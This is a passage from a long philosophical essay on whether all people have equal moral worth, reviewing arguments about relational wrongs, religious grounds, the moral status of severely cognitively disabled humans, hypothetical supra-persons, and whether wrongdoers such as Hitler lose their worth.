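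Rights can secure much of what people expect from equality. Steinhoff has pointed out that equal rights are not enough for a decent society. If the only right anyone had was to enslave whomever they defeated, everyone would have the same rights and many people would be slaves. What the rights are therefore matters more than whether they are equal. But rights of Husi's kind only set a minimum. Most of what Professor Rush proposed in Knowersville, such as extra votes and better schools for people with high scores, need not violate anyone's basic rights, so someone who believes in a hierarchy could accept the minimum and keep the hierarchy above it.

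Other doubters question the idea of worth itself. Hector Wittwer holds that the concept is irrelevant to the dispute over equality. His chapter appears in *Do all persons have equal moral worth?* (2015), a collection edited by Steinhoff that grew out of a workshop in Hong Kong. In the same book, Sher defends equality, Steinhoff opposes it, and Arneson calls it "neither acceptable nor rejectable".

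McBride keeps the concept of worth but denies that we can compare one person's worth with another's. He agrees that the best arguments for equal worth fail. In his view, a being has worth if what happens to it matters to it, and human worth is neither equal nor unequal. He thinks political and legal equality can do without equal worth. But if people's worth cannot be compared, a boatman who always rescues landowners before labourers has not misjudged their worth. To object to the boatman, we need a rule for choosing between people, such as drawing lots, and we then have to defend that rule to someone who thinks landowners should come first.

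### Reasons that people could accept

Gosepath (2015), in *On the (Re)Construction and Basic Concepts of the Morality of Equal Respect*, concedes that nobody is likely to derive equality from premises that are not already moral, and offers what he calls a weak justification. Anyone who tells other people what they ought to do must be ready to give them reasons, because moral judgments are not orders. A rule has not been justified to people who accept the reasons only because of threats or manipulation. Gosepath concludes that a rule is justified only if free and equal persons who want to regulate their life together could rationally agree to it. He thinks such people would never agree to their own humiliation.

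An aristocrat will object to the words "free and equal" and reply that he owes reasons only to his peers. This reply is hard to defend if he also believes that peasants have a duty to obey him, because he is then telling them what they ought to do while refusing to say why. He could give up that belief and rely on force, as Nietzsche's nobles might. Or he could offer the peasants a reason they accept, such as that the gods arranged the ranks. Gosepath can say that they would reject this reason if they were free to think it through, but some of them might still accept it.

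### The wrong of treating people as inferiors

In *Humanity without Dignity* (2017), Andrea Sangiovanni starts from the wrong of treating people as inferiors and uses it to explain why we owe them treatment as equals. Philosophers call this the relation-first view. It reverses the usual order of explanation, since most egalitarians say that treating people as inferiors is wrong because people are equals.

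Sangiovanni's account can't condemn every ranking, since a conductor doesn't wrong the violinists by having authority over them. Van Wietmarschen (2024), in *Moral equality and social hierarchy*, defines a social hierarchy as a set of social norms that require people to value some members of a group more than others. On this definition, whether a hierarchy exists is a question of social fact, separate from whether it is objectionable. Sangiovanni therefore has to say what makes some rankings wrong. He considers five ways of treating people as inferiors: dehumanising them, treating them as children, as objects or as mere instruments, and stigmatising them. He thinks these are wrong when they involve "social cruelty", which means wrongfully using someone's vulnerability to attack or destroy their ability to develop and maintain an integral sense of self. People need this ability to enjoy the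 most important things in life.

The variations objection has less force here, because Sangiovanni says that this ability exposes people to a certain kind of harm, not that it gives them worth. If Ben's sense of self is more fragile than Cora's, Ben may need more protection, as Vlastos's threatened New Yorker did, but it doesn't follow that either is worth more.

Floris raises two objections. In the first, five people will die unless Jack breaks either John's arm or the wing of John's canary. Jack bears John no ill will and explains himself apologetically. Floris argues that, since neither injury would be social cruelty, the relation-first view gives Jack no reason to choose the canary and implies that he should toss a coin. Floris thinks the view is wrong to ignore the difference in value between a man and a bird.

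A defender can reply that John would suffer a greater harm, because he can understand what has happened to him and has plans that depend on the arm. Floris anticipates this reply and objects that the decision would then depend on a property of John's, which the relation-first view was supposed to avoid. This objection seems too quick, because Sangiovanni can deny that such properties give people higher worth and still say that they affect how badly someone can be hurt. If we stipulate that John and the bird would lose equally, tossing a coin seems less absurd, and Singer would accept it.

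The second objection concerns rights. Floris imagines Thomas, a chief executive who humiliates his assistant Susan with abusive emails. Sangiovanni can say that Thomas attacks something of great value to Susan. Floris replies that this doesn't yet show that Thomas owes *her* anything, because what is good for Susan gives him a reason to act for her sake only if Susan herself matters. His emails might instead be wrong because the world is better with less social cruelty, or because nobody should engage in it. In either case, Thomas would act wrongly without wronging Susan.

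This objection is stronger, but Sangiovanni has a partial answer. He holds that any being with a conscious view of what is good or bad for it matters in its own right, so he can say that Susan matters before he addresses equality. Floris is correct that this answer appeals to a property, but the property only has to explain why Susan matters. The wrong of social cruelty can explain why nobody may treat her as an inferior. Someone who thinks worth comes in degrees can still ask whether everyone who matters in this way matters to the same degree.

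The relation-first view has an advantage in an argument with a slaveholder because he need not first agree that slaves are his equals. He only has to admit that owning people and selling their children attacks their sense of who they are, and that doing this is wrong. He may deny that it is wrong. Sangiovanni defines social cruelty as a *wrongful* use of vulnerability, so a slaveholder who thinks he is entitled to his slaves will say the definition doesn't apply to him.

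The view is less able to explain what is wrong with a ranking when the people ranked are unaware of it. Suppose that a hospital gives labourers' lives half the weight of lawyers' lives when it allocates beds, and that no patient ever finds out. The hospital may not have attacked anyone's sense of self, but it still seems to have wronged the labourers who died for lack of a bed.

### A fiction worth living by

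In 2024 the political theorist Paul Sagar published *Basic Equality*, which bases equality on a fiction. Gilabert (2024), in a review also titled *Basic Equality*, explains that Sagar begins with people's psychological tendency to divide the world into sharply separate kinds and to think of each kind as having an essence. This tendency has helped people to see some groups as lesser kinds of human, but it also lets them believe that all humans share a single essence. Christianity spread one version of that belief. A secular version became dominant after the Second World War, when liberal democracies wanted to contrast themselves with fascism and communism.

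Sagar thinks there is no human essence. He calls the idea a "double fiction", because we act as if the essence existed and as if it alone determined how much people matter. He recommends that we keep doing this, since societies immersed in the fiction have less cruelty and injustice. He also thinks our commitment can survive even if we know it rests on a fiction. A banknote likewise still buys bread although everyone knows it is only paper. This helps distinguish his proposal from a noble lie, because he is not asking rulers to deceive anyone.

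His claim about cruelty is plausible, and studies of dehumanization bear on it, but testing it requires comparing egalitarian societies with a society that believed in unequal worth and gave everyone strong rights, not just with slave societies. Husi would recommend something like that society, and if it were just as gentle as an egalitarian one, Sagar's argument would give us no reason to prefer the fiction of equal worth.

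Gilabert objects mainly to Sagar's view that equality depends on our attitudes. Sagar writes that if we collectively stop treating each other as basic equals, "we will stop being basic equals". Gilabert thinks that people are equals even if nobody regards them as such, and that our attitudes should reflect this. He also argues that relativism leads to contradiction. If one group's deepest values support equality and another's oppose it, both would be right. We could avoid the contradiction by saying that each group is right only from its own point of view, but then the two would not really disagree, and they plainly do.

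If the Nazis had won the war and raised every later generation, including disabled people, to believe that some lives are unworthy of life, then on Sagar's view patients in German hospitals would have stopped being anyone's equals. He could reply that killing them would still have been cruel, and that we are right by our own values to condemn it. This reply is consistent, but it makes equality matter only as a means of preventing cruelty.

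Sagar wants to reassure people who are already committed to equality, and doesn't expect to persuade a bigot who is untroubled by cruelty. He may have more success with a kind person who believes in rank, who can learn from history how often rankings have led to cruelty, though that person may answer that his own ranking will be different. Gilabert thinks Sagar has given up too early on finding a foundation for equality, because philosophers have only recently begun to look for one seriously.

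### In the image of God

A religious foundation would make equality independent of human attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002) names the Christian idea of God's love for all human beings as one significant source of the belief in equal worth. Waldron still appeals to religion, writing in a passage Steinhoff quotes that even a terrorist is "man-created-in-the-image-of-God" and that this limits what others may do to him. Steinhoff replies that there are also limits on what we may do to a cat, even though nobody thinks God made cats in his image.

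Pojman distinguishes two religious arguments. In the first, God created all humans with the same amount of some valuable property. If we can't observe this property, our only reason to believe in it is that we have good reason to accept the religion as a whole. In the second, which he calls the argument from grace, people may differ in value, but God loves them all equally, as a father loves his children, and commands them to care for one another.

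The argument from grace is the better of the two because it answers both questions about thresholds. The line falls where it does because God has taken every human being as his child, including newborn babies and people who will never be able to reason. Differences above the line don't count because this kind of love is not a reward for ability. The argument can also support both claims Waldron makes in *One Another's Equals*. According to the New York Review of Books, he calls them "continuous equality", meaning that humans do not differ in fundamental worth, and "distinctive equality", which places humans above other animals.

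Pojman admits that belief in God does not guarantee equality, since God could have created people unequal. He also derives your right to my help from a duty I owe to God. But the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1955 that if someone harms a neighbour in breach of the Ten Commandments, they violate a duty to God, but it doesn't follow that the neighbour had any right. Killing you would then be like slashing a painting God was fond of, a wrong to God but not to you. To avoid this, a believer has to say that God's love gives you a worth of your own, and not only that God commands me to treat you in certain ways.

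*If Equality, then God* offers non-believers an argument from equality to religion. If people can be equals only if God exists, and we are sure that they are equals, we should believe in God. But suppose a woman is 95 per cent sure that people are equals and 20 per cent sure that God exists. She must then think it at least 75 per cent likely that people are equals and there is no God, which is impossible if equality requires God. She could become more religious or less egalitarian, but she could also reject the claim that equality requires God. She should do so unless she finds the case against every secular account of equality very convincing.

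Pojman claims less than the blog post does. He says that equality needs some metaphysical explanation, but allows that the Stoic belief in a part of God within everyone would also serve. He then asks why someone who has to assume a doubtful religion to justify equality should not simply assume equality. He quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that assuming what one wants has "all the virtues of theft over honest toil". But assuming a creator who bestows equality is open to the same objection, unless there is independent evidence for such a creator. Pojman doesn't try to provide any in the paper, and he grants that equal worth is to a considerable degree "a mystery of faith".

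The argument from grace also gives non-believers a model of worth that someone confers and nobody has to earn. Feinberg's attitude of respect is a similar, secular idea. But no human being loves everyone, so non-believers still have to explain why we should all adopt towards everyone an attitude that comes naturally only towards a few people.

Religious arguments for equality have most force against a believer in hierarchy who shares the faith. A Christian can remind him that Jesus told his followers to love their enemies, because God makes the sun rise on the evil and the good alike. But Sepúlveda was a Christian and thought the conquest was compatible with his faith. Pojman finds it a "puzzling irony" that slavery and other gross inequalities flourished for most of the time that people held the religious premises, and that equality spread as belief in those premises declined. One explanation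 is that equal love doesn't imply equal authority. A lord can believe that God loves him and his serfs equally but has appointed him to rule them. To answer him, a Christian egalitarian has to argue, as Locke did, that God has made no such appointment.

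## Severe cognitive disability and beings with greater capacities, 1972 to 2026

Unlike the argument from grace, secular accounts that base full moral status on an individual's mental capacities usually exclude newborn babies. Most babies acquire these capacities later, but a small number never do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* uses the term "radically cognitively disabled" for humans with a condition, dating from birth or early life, that has kept them from developing self-consciousness, practical reasoning or the ability to respond to moral demands. The term is a philosophical category, not a medical diagnosis. Few philosophers now deny that people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities have full moral status.

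### Tooley's criterion

In *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), Michael Tooley asked what a being must be like to have a serious right to life. His argument has four steps.

1. To say that someone has a right to a thing is, roughly, to say that if they want it, others have a duty not to deprive them of it. A being can therefore have a right only to what it is capable of wanting.
2. A right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences, not just as a living body.
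3. Nobody can want this without having the concept of such a subject and believing that they are one.
4. A being that lacks this concept, or this belief about itself, therefore has no right to life.

Tooley supports the second step by imagining that a man's brain is reprogrammed to replace all his memories, beliefs and character. We would say that the man had not survived, even though his body had. Tooley also adjusts the first step to protect people who are asleep, people who are temporarily depressed, and slaves whose masters have conditioned them to want slavery. All of them have the concepts they need to want life or freedom, even if they don't want it at the moment.

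Tooley concluded that newborn babies have no right to life because they don't have the concept of a continuing self, but that some adult animals may have this right. He also thought society would be happier if infanticide were acceptable, because most people would prefer not to raise children with severe disabilities.

The first step is the weakest. If someone gives a newborn girl a drug that will make her blind, Tooley can say that the woman she becomes will have a right that the drug violates. But if the drug stops her mind from ever developing, nobody will ever exist who can want the abilities she lost, so on Tooley's analysis the drug violates nobody's right to them. The lesser injury therefore violates a right, while the greater one does not. *Beyond infanticide* similarly argues that accounts permitting infanticide also fail to prohibit much worse acts. Tooley could answer that stunting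 the girl's mind is wrong for some reason other than her rights, but then killing her might also be wrong for such a reason.

### McMahan's two tiers

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan takes a less extreme position, dividing morality into two tiers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, a being in the upper tier has a right not to be killed that normally holds even when killing it would do more good overall. We may treat a being in the lower tier in whatever way is best overall, as long as we count its own good. He places self-conscious persons in the upper tier and animals, fetuses, newborn babies and radically disabled humans in the lower one.

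McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, also argues that an interest in staying alive depends partly on how good the rest of one's life would be, and is weaker if one has little psychological connection with one's future self. To use invented figures, suppose that a newborn has 800 units of well-being ahead of it and an adult has 400. Multiplying the newborn's total by 0.05, because its connection is so slight, gives it an interest in living of 40. Multiplying the adult's by 0.9 gives her an interest of 360. On this view, the newborn's interest may be weighed against everyone else's, but nobody may kill the adult to save five people like her, even though their interests add up to 1,800.

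McMahan observes that most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save an adult human, but that nobody proposes killing a human whose capacities are lower than a chimpanzee's, even to save several lives. He has found no satisfactory justification for this difference. His earlier article *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996) lists three ways to remove it. We could treat these humans as we have treated animals, treat animals as we have treated these humans, or bring the two standards closer together. He chooses the third, and suggests that our beliefs about causing pain to these humans could stay as they are while our beliefs about causing pain to animals change greatly.

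McMahan's view therefore doesn't permit painful experiments on disabled people, but it makes killing a radically disabled human less serious than killing a person. If we may kill a chimpanzee to save several people, then the capacities of a comparable human wouldn't forbid killing him for the same purpose. McMahan would say that other people have strong reasons to respect the love of the man's parents and siblings. This is true, but those reasons, like the mother's veto in Binding's scheme, don't protect a man whose family has died or abandoned him.

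McMahan acknowledges that his discount for weak psychological connection also has a highly counterintuitive result. If an injury before birth causes a child to lose a leg, it frustrates the strong interests of the person she becomes. But if it leaves her radically cognitively disabled, she never acquires strong interests in having a normal mind, so the objection for her sake is weaker. McMahan suggests that the main reason to prevent such an injury is impersonal, in that it is better for someone to live the richer life, whoever it is. That is a reason to prevent the injury, but it doesn't explain why most people think the injury is wrong, which is because of what it does to the child herself.

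### Less than full status, and none

Neither Tooley nor McMahan thinks that a being who can feel counts for nothing. Tooley holds that it is not seriously wrong to kill a newborn kitten but is seriously wrong to torture one for an hour. On his view, a kitten can want pain to stop, so it can have a right not to be tortured. McMahan says that beneficence requires us to consider the interests of radically disabled humans for their own sake. Both think that moral status varies among humans and that some humans lack full status.

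The view that some humans have no moral worth is much rarer. Some philosophers imply it without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant's theory has no partial moral status, so on a strict reading anyone who lacks autonomy has no moral status.

Many of the disabled people killed in the T4 programme met Tooley's criterion for a right to life, but it would have protected them only if officials had applied it honestly.

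Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas argue that we are more certain that all humans are equals than we are of any argument against it, so we may reject such arguments without finding the mistake. This is a reasonable response to a clever argument for a monstrous conclusion, but it is less secure here because many people are also confident that a chimpanzee's life counts for less than a human's and that species alone can't matter so much. At least one of these convictions must be given up, unless something other than species distinguishes humans with severe cognitive disabilities from chimpanzees.

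### Potential and genes

A baby will normally learn to reason, and a kitten won't. If the potential to reason is enough for full moral status, babies have that status. The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no right to command its armed forces. Potential can still give us some duties. We teach children about politics because they will vote one day, and we would wrong them if we didn't. But we don't let them vote at six, so potential doesn't give someone all the rights that go with what they may become. Potential also can't be a basis for the status of humans who will never be able to reason.

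Matthew Liao proposed in 2010 that having the *genetic basis* for moral agency is enough for full moral status. A boy whose brain was deprived of oxygen at birth may have no potential for moral agency in the ordinary sense, but the injury did not change his genes, so he qualifies.

The usual objection to Liao's view is that a human embryo has the same genetic basis, so it would have the same moral status as a child. Yet if a rescuer in a burning fertility clinic could save either a child or a tray of a hundred frozen embryos, most of us think she should save the child. Liao could reply that beings of equal status may have unequal claims to rescue because one has more to lose, but an embryo that would otherwise develop has a whole life to lose. He would have to discount that loss, as McMahan does, or accept that the choice is harder than most of us think.

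His account also has trouble with genetic disabilities. We would have to say which genomes contain the basis for moral agency, and a small difference might then decide whether a child had full moral status. Even if we could draw that line, we would need to know why genes matter when the capacity they usually produce is missing.

Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Surovell appeal to what a disabled human *could have been*. A boy with a severe cognitive disability could easily have been able to reason, whereas a dog could have done so only if a great deal had been different. David DeGrazia objects that bad luck doesn't explain higher status. The boy's misfortune may be a reason to help him, but this account also makes sacrificing him harder to justify than sacrificing an animal that feels exactly as much, merely because he came close to having abilities that neither has. Future technology might also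 make it possible to give some animals those abilities.

### Belonging to the species

Another proposal gives full moral status to every member of a species whose members are characteristically able to reason. This covers all radically disabled humans, and it isn't biased towards our own species, since it would also cover a disabled member of a rational species from another planet.

McMahan tests the idea that an individual's moral status depends on the capacities characteristic of its species by imagining Superchimps, chimpanzees with greatly enhanced cognitive abilities. If Superchimps came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, reason would become normal for the species, and every ordinary chimpanzee would rise in status without changing. A defender can reply that whether a trait is characteristic of a species doesn't depend on how many members have it, and that humans would still be a rational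 species even if a disease destroyed most people's reason.

But suppose the Superchimps become a separate species, and one of them is born with a disability that leaves it exactly as clever as an ordinary chimpanzee. On this proposal, the disabled Superchimp has full status and the ordinary chimpanzee does not, although they differ only in classification. Ancestry and the ability to interbreed determine an animal's species, and it is hard to see why either should matter so much.

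Cora Diamond and other philosophers answer that "human being" is not just a biological term. In learning what a human being is, we also learn that human beings have names and that we don't eat them. On their view, we don't first classify a disabled child and then look for an argument that she matters. This describes our attitudes well, but people who share the concept disagree about whether it applies to embryos and about what it requires. Aristotle applied it to natural slaves and still defended owning them.

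### Capacities that people realize with help

Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum proposed in 2014 that a being can have a sophisticated capacity in an incomplete form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their model is someone learning the piano. When a beginner slowly presses the right keys, her movements are an incomplete form of piano playing because she is trying to learn.

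A father can intend for his baby to learn to reason, even though she can't intend it herself. When he smiles and waits for her to smile back, he is teaching her to take turns, and her smile is an incomplete form of following a rule. This holds only if it is reasonable for him to have this aim and what she does is a feasible way of pursuing it.

Jaworska and Tannenbaum's account extends to many people who will never reason independently. A disabled man's carer should want him to flourish, and they think that a flourishing human life includes the development of reason. Even if he can't achieve this, his carer can use it as a standard and aim for the next best thing. A dog can flourish without reasoning, so its owner has no such standard. The account applies to the man even if he has no carer, just as someone can have the ability to play squash without having a partner.

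This account explains why teaching a disabled child seems unlike training a dog to do tricks. But it depends on the claim that reason is part of a good life for the child and not for the dog. If that is true because she is human, the account still relies on species. It also excludes humans who can't take part in even the simplest exchange. Jaworska and Tannenbaum argue only that incomplete capacities raise someone's moral status, not that they raise it to full moral status.

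### Kittay's objections

The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has a daughter, Sesha, with cerebral palsy and severe cognitive disabilities. At thirty-three Sesha couldn't speak, walk on her own or look after herself. Kittay describes her as sociable and affectionate, and says she loves music and playing in water. The Philosophical Salon's *How do we define what is human and what is not?* explains that Kittay and other advocates use examples like this to show that we find dismissive attitudes to disabled people repugnant.

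Kittay's first objection is factual. In 1996 McMahan described the people he was writing about as "almost entirely unresponsive to their environment and to other people". He also wrote that the profoundly impaired are incapable of aesthetic pleasures and deep personal relations. These descriptions don't fit Sesha. Kittay doubts that we can say with any certainty that someone is human and has the cognitive capacities of an animal, and she says she does not know what the comparison means.

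In *Radical Cognitive Limitation* (2009), McMahan replies with an argument from development. When a fetus first becomes conscious, its mental capacities are all lower than an adult chimpanzee's, but within a few years the child's are all higher. The brain develops gradually, and an injury or genetic defect could stop this development at any point, such as the seventh month of pregnancy. There could therefore be a human whose capacities never reach a chimpanzee's. McMahan says that people who love music may not be radically limited in his sense if no animal can appreciate it, though he adds that one could still ask whether musical appreciation affects moral status.

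The reply shows that such humans are possible, but Kittay's complaint still matters. If loving music takes someone out of the category, the category is much smaller than words like "severely impaired" suggest, and readers will still apply the conclusions to people like Sesha. Outsiders can easily misjudge someone's mind, as the social worker did with Carrie Buck's baby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more time families and professionals spend with people who seem unable to communicate, the more they find they can discern about those people's wishes and moods.

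If assessors judged 1,000 people to be below McMahan's line and were right in 95 per cent of cases, fifty people would wrongly lose protection, and most of them would be unable to object. This risk is a strong reason for the law to presume that every human has full status. It is a rather weak foundation for equal worth, however, because it would disappear if the assessments were always right.

Kittay's second objection is that McMahan considers only what a being is like in itself. She holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral status. This includes people with no living relatives, since they are still someone's child. But a puppy is also someone's child, and if Kittay means a *human* mother's child, she needs to explain why that relation matters more than species membership does.

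McMahan compares belonging to the same species with belonging to the same race, since neither involves affection, cooperation or shared values. He also points out that special relationships give reasons only to those who stand in them. A father has a reason to care for his daughter that a stranger lacks. But if she has full moral status, even a Martian, who is related to no human, must have a reason not to kill her. The relation could still be a fact about her that everyone should respect, but Kittay would then need to argue for that.

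*Discoursive humanity as a transcendental basis for cognitive disability ethics and policies* suggests that examining the convictions behind this dispute would be more useful than trying to prove either side right. That may be good advice for academic discussion, but hospital committees still have to decide whose lives to protect.

### Permanent unconsciousness

A baby born with anencephaly lacks the higher parts of the brain and is never conscious, so nothing can feel good or bad to it and it will never want anything. If any living human has no inherent worth, such a baby seems to be the clearest case.

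If B can neither gain nor lose anything, a rescuer weighing benefits to A and B will count zero for B whether B's weight is 1 or 0, so the rescue case can't settle the disagreement. An egalitarian can give the baby's interests full weight without changing any decision, because the baby has no interests. The disagreement must be about rights that don't depend on interests, such as a right against surgeons taking one's organs.

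A species account gives an anencephalic baby a right not to be killed. McMahan objects that if killing the baby is seriously wrong, then killing an animal that could never be conscious must also be seriously wrong, which he finds unacceptable. Warren Quinn's theory suggests that the baby is a living human organism but not yet, or not fully, a human being. One could then say that all human beings have equal worth and that the baby is not a counterexample. But "human being" would no longer mean what it means in the Universal Declaration, and anyone could defend equality this way by redefining the term to exclude whoever doesn't fit.

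It seems better to admit that we may owe nothing *to* a being that can never be conscious, and to be very careful in deciding which beings those are. We would still have duties about such a being, as we do about a corpse, and its parents' grief would matter a great deal. A patient who has permanently lost consciousness is different, because he once had wishes about what should happen to his body, and ignoring them may wrong the man he was. Doctors find consciousness hard to detect, so some patients who seem unconscious may not be. Admitting that a being with anencephaly has no moral worth does not support ranking the worth of anyone who can feel.

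The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby proposed in *The End of Personhood* (2024) that her field stop asking whether such patients are persons. She argued that the concept is unhelpful at best and harmful at worst, and that bioethicists should instead ask directly how to treat a particular being and why, using concepts such as interests, sentience and recognition respect. The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the article with a set of replies.

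Her proposal would improve many discussions. People can argue for years about whether an unconscious man is a person, but questions about whether he can feel pain, what he wanted and who depends on him are more likely to be answered. Benjamin Sachs had made a similar case against the phrase "moral status" in 2011, arguing that the real debate is about which attributes give someone which rights.

But a defender of personhood can reply that the new terms leave the old problem unsolved. We can't tell how much recognition respect we owe an anencephalic baby or an unconscious man until we know what standing each has. Interests and sentience are easier to apply, but by themselves they don't explain why nobody may conscript Abe the rower for the greater good. Explaining that requires a theory of who has rights, whether or not the theory uses the word "person".

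### Kagan's hierarchy

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Kagan openly defends a hierarchy of moral status. He thinks that animals matter morally but that people matter more, because they have greater psychological capacities. A higher status gives more weight to a being's interests and makes its rights harder to override. Kagan recognises that the same reasoning could rank some people above others.

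His main answer is practical. Moral rules have to suit creatures like us, who know little about one another's minds and are easily tempted to favour ourselves, so we couldn't use a rule that gave a separate status to every degree of ability. A workable hierarchy would have only a few broad levels, and ordinary people would all be on the same one.

For example, a rule might give a weight of 1 to any being with a capacity of at least 50 out of 100, 0.4 to those between 20 and 50, and 0.1 to the rest. Ben at 60 and Cora at 95 would be equals. This is still a threshold theory, with two thresholds, but it explains both why the lines fall where they do and why differences within each band don't count. We need lines that we can apply reliably, and finer ones would do more harm than good.

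Like the practical rule that Arneson considered, this explanation would not apply in Knowersville. Kagan could reply that people there would still abuse the results, and they probably would. But his argument would then support equality only as a wise policy, not as a truth about what people are worth. Cora might still count for more than Ben. Radically disabled humans would also have a lower status, unless what they could have been raises it.

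### Beings who might outrank us

Kagan accepts that beings with much greater capacities than ours would count for more than we do. McMahan considers the same possibility by imagining "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Suppose we may kill one innocent person only if this is the only way to save about 1,000 others from murder. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons might be enough to justify killing one ordinary person, and that killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

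Two of his figures are consistent. If one supra-person counts for about 1.1 ordinary people, then 900 supra-persons count for about 990 ordinary people, and the 1,000 supra-persons needed to justify killing one of their own count for about 1,100. This gap between supra-persons and ordinary people is very small compared with the one between humans and chimpanzees.

However, the example doesn't show that supra-persons would have a higher *status*, because McMahan also supposes that they live longer and are capable of greater well-being. They would then lose more by dying, as a human loses more than a rabbit. Douglas (2012), in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, discusses a model of DeGrazia's on which every being that can feel has the same status but some have more or stronger interests. On that model, we might save a supra-person before a human without thinking that she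 has a higher status. To test whether status matters, we should imagine supra-persons who reason better than we do but whose lives are only as good and as long as ours, so that they would lose exactly what we would lose by dying. It is much less plausible that it would be harder to justify sacrificing them than sacrificing us.

Allen Buchanan argued in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that being a person is a threshold, with no moral status above it. In a passage McMahan quotes, he says increasing someone's practical rationality would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". People already differ greatly in such abilities, and we don't conclude that their status differs.

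McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of the same capacities would not give a being higher moral status, but he thinks enhancement might also produce a new kind of capacity, as self-consciousness once arose from simpler animal capacities. Supra-persons might directly experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them far better moral agents than empathy makes us. McMahan finds it "too congenial to be true" that the only important line falls just below us. He concedes that these speculations prove nothing.

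Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2013), agrees that such "post-persons" are possible but argues that we should avoid creating them. He reasons that, just as we sometimes sacrifice animals for our benefit, post-persons might be justified in sacrificing us whenever they could gain something of great value, even outside emergencies.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible but denies that creating them must be wrong, since benefits might make up for the harms. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) objects that Agar favours ordinary persons. If post-persons did matter more, an argument that considered mainly our losses would underrate their gains.

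Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan's defence of a single threshold fails. His own reply to people who worry about the unenhanced is that enhancement might make it easier to justify sacrificing ordinary humans without worsening the overall distribution of protection from harm. For instance, if scientists enhanced chimpanzees, the chimpanzees might gain much more protection than humans lost.

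Anyone who ranks people by how well they reason has to accept a place below any being who reasons better, just as Lincoln argued that a slaveholder who justified slavery by superior intellect would have to accept a more intelligent master. Accepting that place is at least consistent, but if he says that everyone above his own level is equal, we should suspect that he has drawn the line to suit himself. Egalitarians are open to the same suspicion when they place all humans above all animals and nothing above humans, so they need a reason for the line that doesn't depend on which side of it they are on.

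McMahan's argument from new capacities does not support ranking the people who exist now. He imagines supra-persons with a kind of capacity that we lack, and no living person differs from other persons in that way. Einstein was much better at physics than his neighbours, but they could also reason, make promises and understand what it meant to wrong someone. One could believe that a being with a wholly new kind of mind would outrank us all and still hold that Einstein and his neighbours were equals.

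## Whether wrongdoers lose their worth, 1991 to 2026

Ranking people by their conduct avoids some of the difficulties of ranking them by their capacities. Nobody chooses to be born with a poor memory, but people are responsible for much of what they do to others. Many people who would never say that a brilliant man counts for more than his neighbours will say that a genocidal dictator counts for less. Steinhoff agrees with them and thinks egalitarians have no good answer.

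### Hitler and Schweitzer

Steinhoff asks us to imagine that Adolf Hitler and Albert Schweitzer, a doctor who spent much of his life running a hospital in what is now Gabon, have fallen into the sea beside our lifeboat. We can save only one. We know that Hitler will never hurt anyone again, for some reason unrelated to repentance. Steinhoff later added that neither man will benefit anyone again, so Schweitzer's future patients don't affect the choice. He thinks egalitarians would have to toss a coin, which almost everyone else would find silly, and he concludes that Schweitzer has greater moral worth.

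Waldron replied in *One Another's Equals* that some moral principles operate outside basic equality, though "under its discipline". These principles allow us to denounce Hitler, punish him and perhaps kill him to prevent further crimes, but not to do any of this to Schweitzer. Steinhoff answers that the rescuer is doing none of these things. Leaving a man to drown goes far beyond denouncing him, and it isn't punishment unless the rescuer intends it to be. If we saved Schweitzer instead of a cat, people would infer that we considered the cat's life less valuable, not that we were punishing it. The rescuer also can't be preventing future crimes if he knows there will be none.

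These answers succeed against Waldron's replies as he stated them. But it is hard to keep in mind that Hitler is now harmless in this case, and some people may react to it as they do because they still fear having him in the boat.

Waldron also argued that rejecting equality has ugly consequences. In his view, Hitler's crimes might tempt us to torture him to death, but a commitment to basic equality helps us remember that he is human and limits what we may do to him. According to *More Equal* (The New York Review of Books, 2018), Waldron's central example is a ruling on targeted killings in which Israel's Supreme Court held that unlawful combatants are not outlaws and keep their human dignity. Steinhoff replies that there are also limits on what we may do to beings of lesser worth, such as cats. He adds that Hitler is as human as anyone, and that even "subhuman" doesn't mean worthless, since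 an upstanding cross between a human and a bonobo might have more worth than a genocidal human.

Steinhoff is right about lesser worth, but he also says that Hitler might have no moral worth, or negative worth, and that rejecting equality allows for this. If so, nothing about Hitler himself would count against torturing him. Waldron's worry is justified for both possibilities, and Steinhoff would need a separate argument to rule them out.

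The rescue case can't provide that argument. If each man would lose 100 units by drowning and Schweitzer has a weight of 1, we should save Schweitzer whether Hitler's weight is 0.99, 0 or −1. We could learn more by changing the odds. Suppose we are certain to reach Hitler if we try, but have only a probability *p* of reaching Schweitzer. Trying to save Schweitzer then has an expected value of 100*p*, and saving Hitler has a value of 100 times his weight. If weights explain the choice, someone who would still row towards Schweitzer with one chance in ten gives Hitler a weight of at most 0.1. Someone who would leave Hitler in the water even if he were the only person there and saving him took no effort gives him a weight of zero or less. People who agree about the original case may well disagree about these cases.

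### Explaining the choice without unequal worth

Since both men have the same amount to lose, even a slight reason to favour Schweitzer is enough to decide who is saved. Unequal worth would be such a reason, but so would desert. Schweitzer has done a great deal of good and Hitler a great deal of evil, so it may be fitting that Schweitzer gets the place in the boat. Steinhoff's argument about punishment doesn't rule this out, because we can give something to the more deserving of two people without punishing the other. A teacher with one spare theatre ticket may give it to her hardest-working pupil without punishing the rest of the class. The comparison with the cat doesn't rule it out either. We need another explanation for leaving the cat behind because a cat can't deserve anything, but Hitler can, so desert could still explain leaving him behind.

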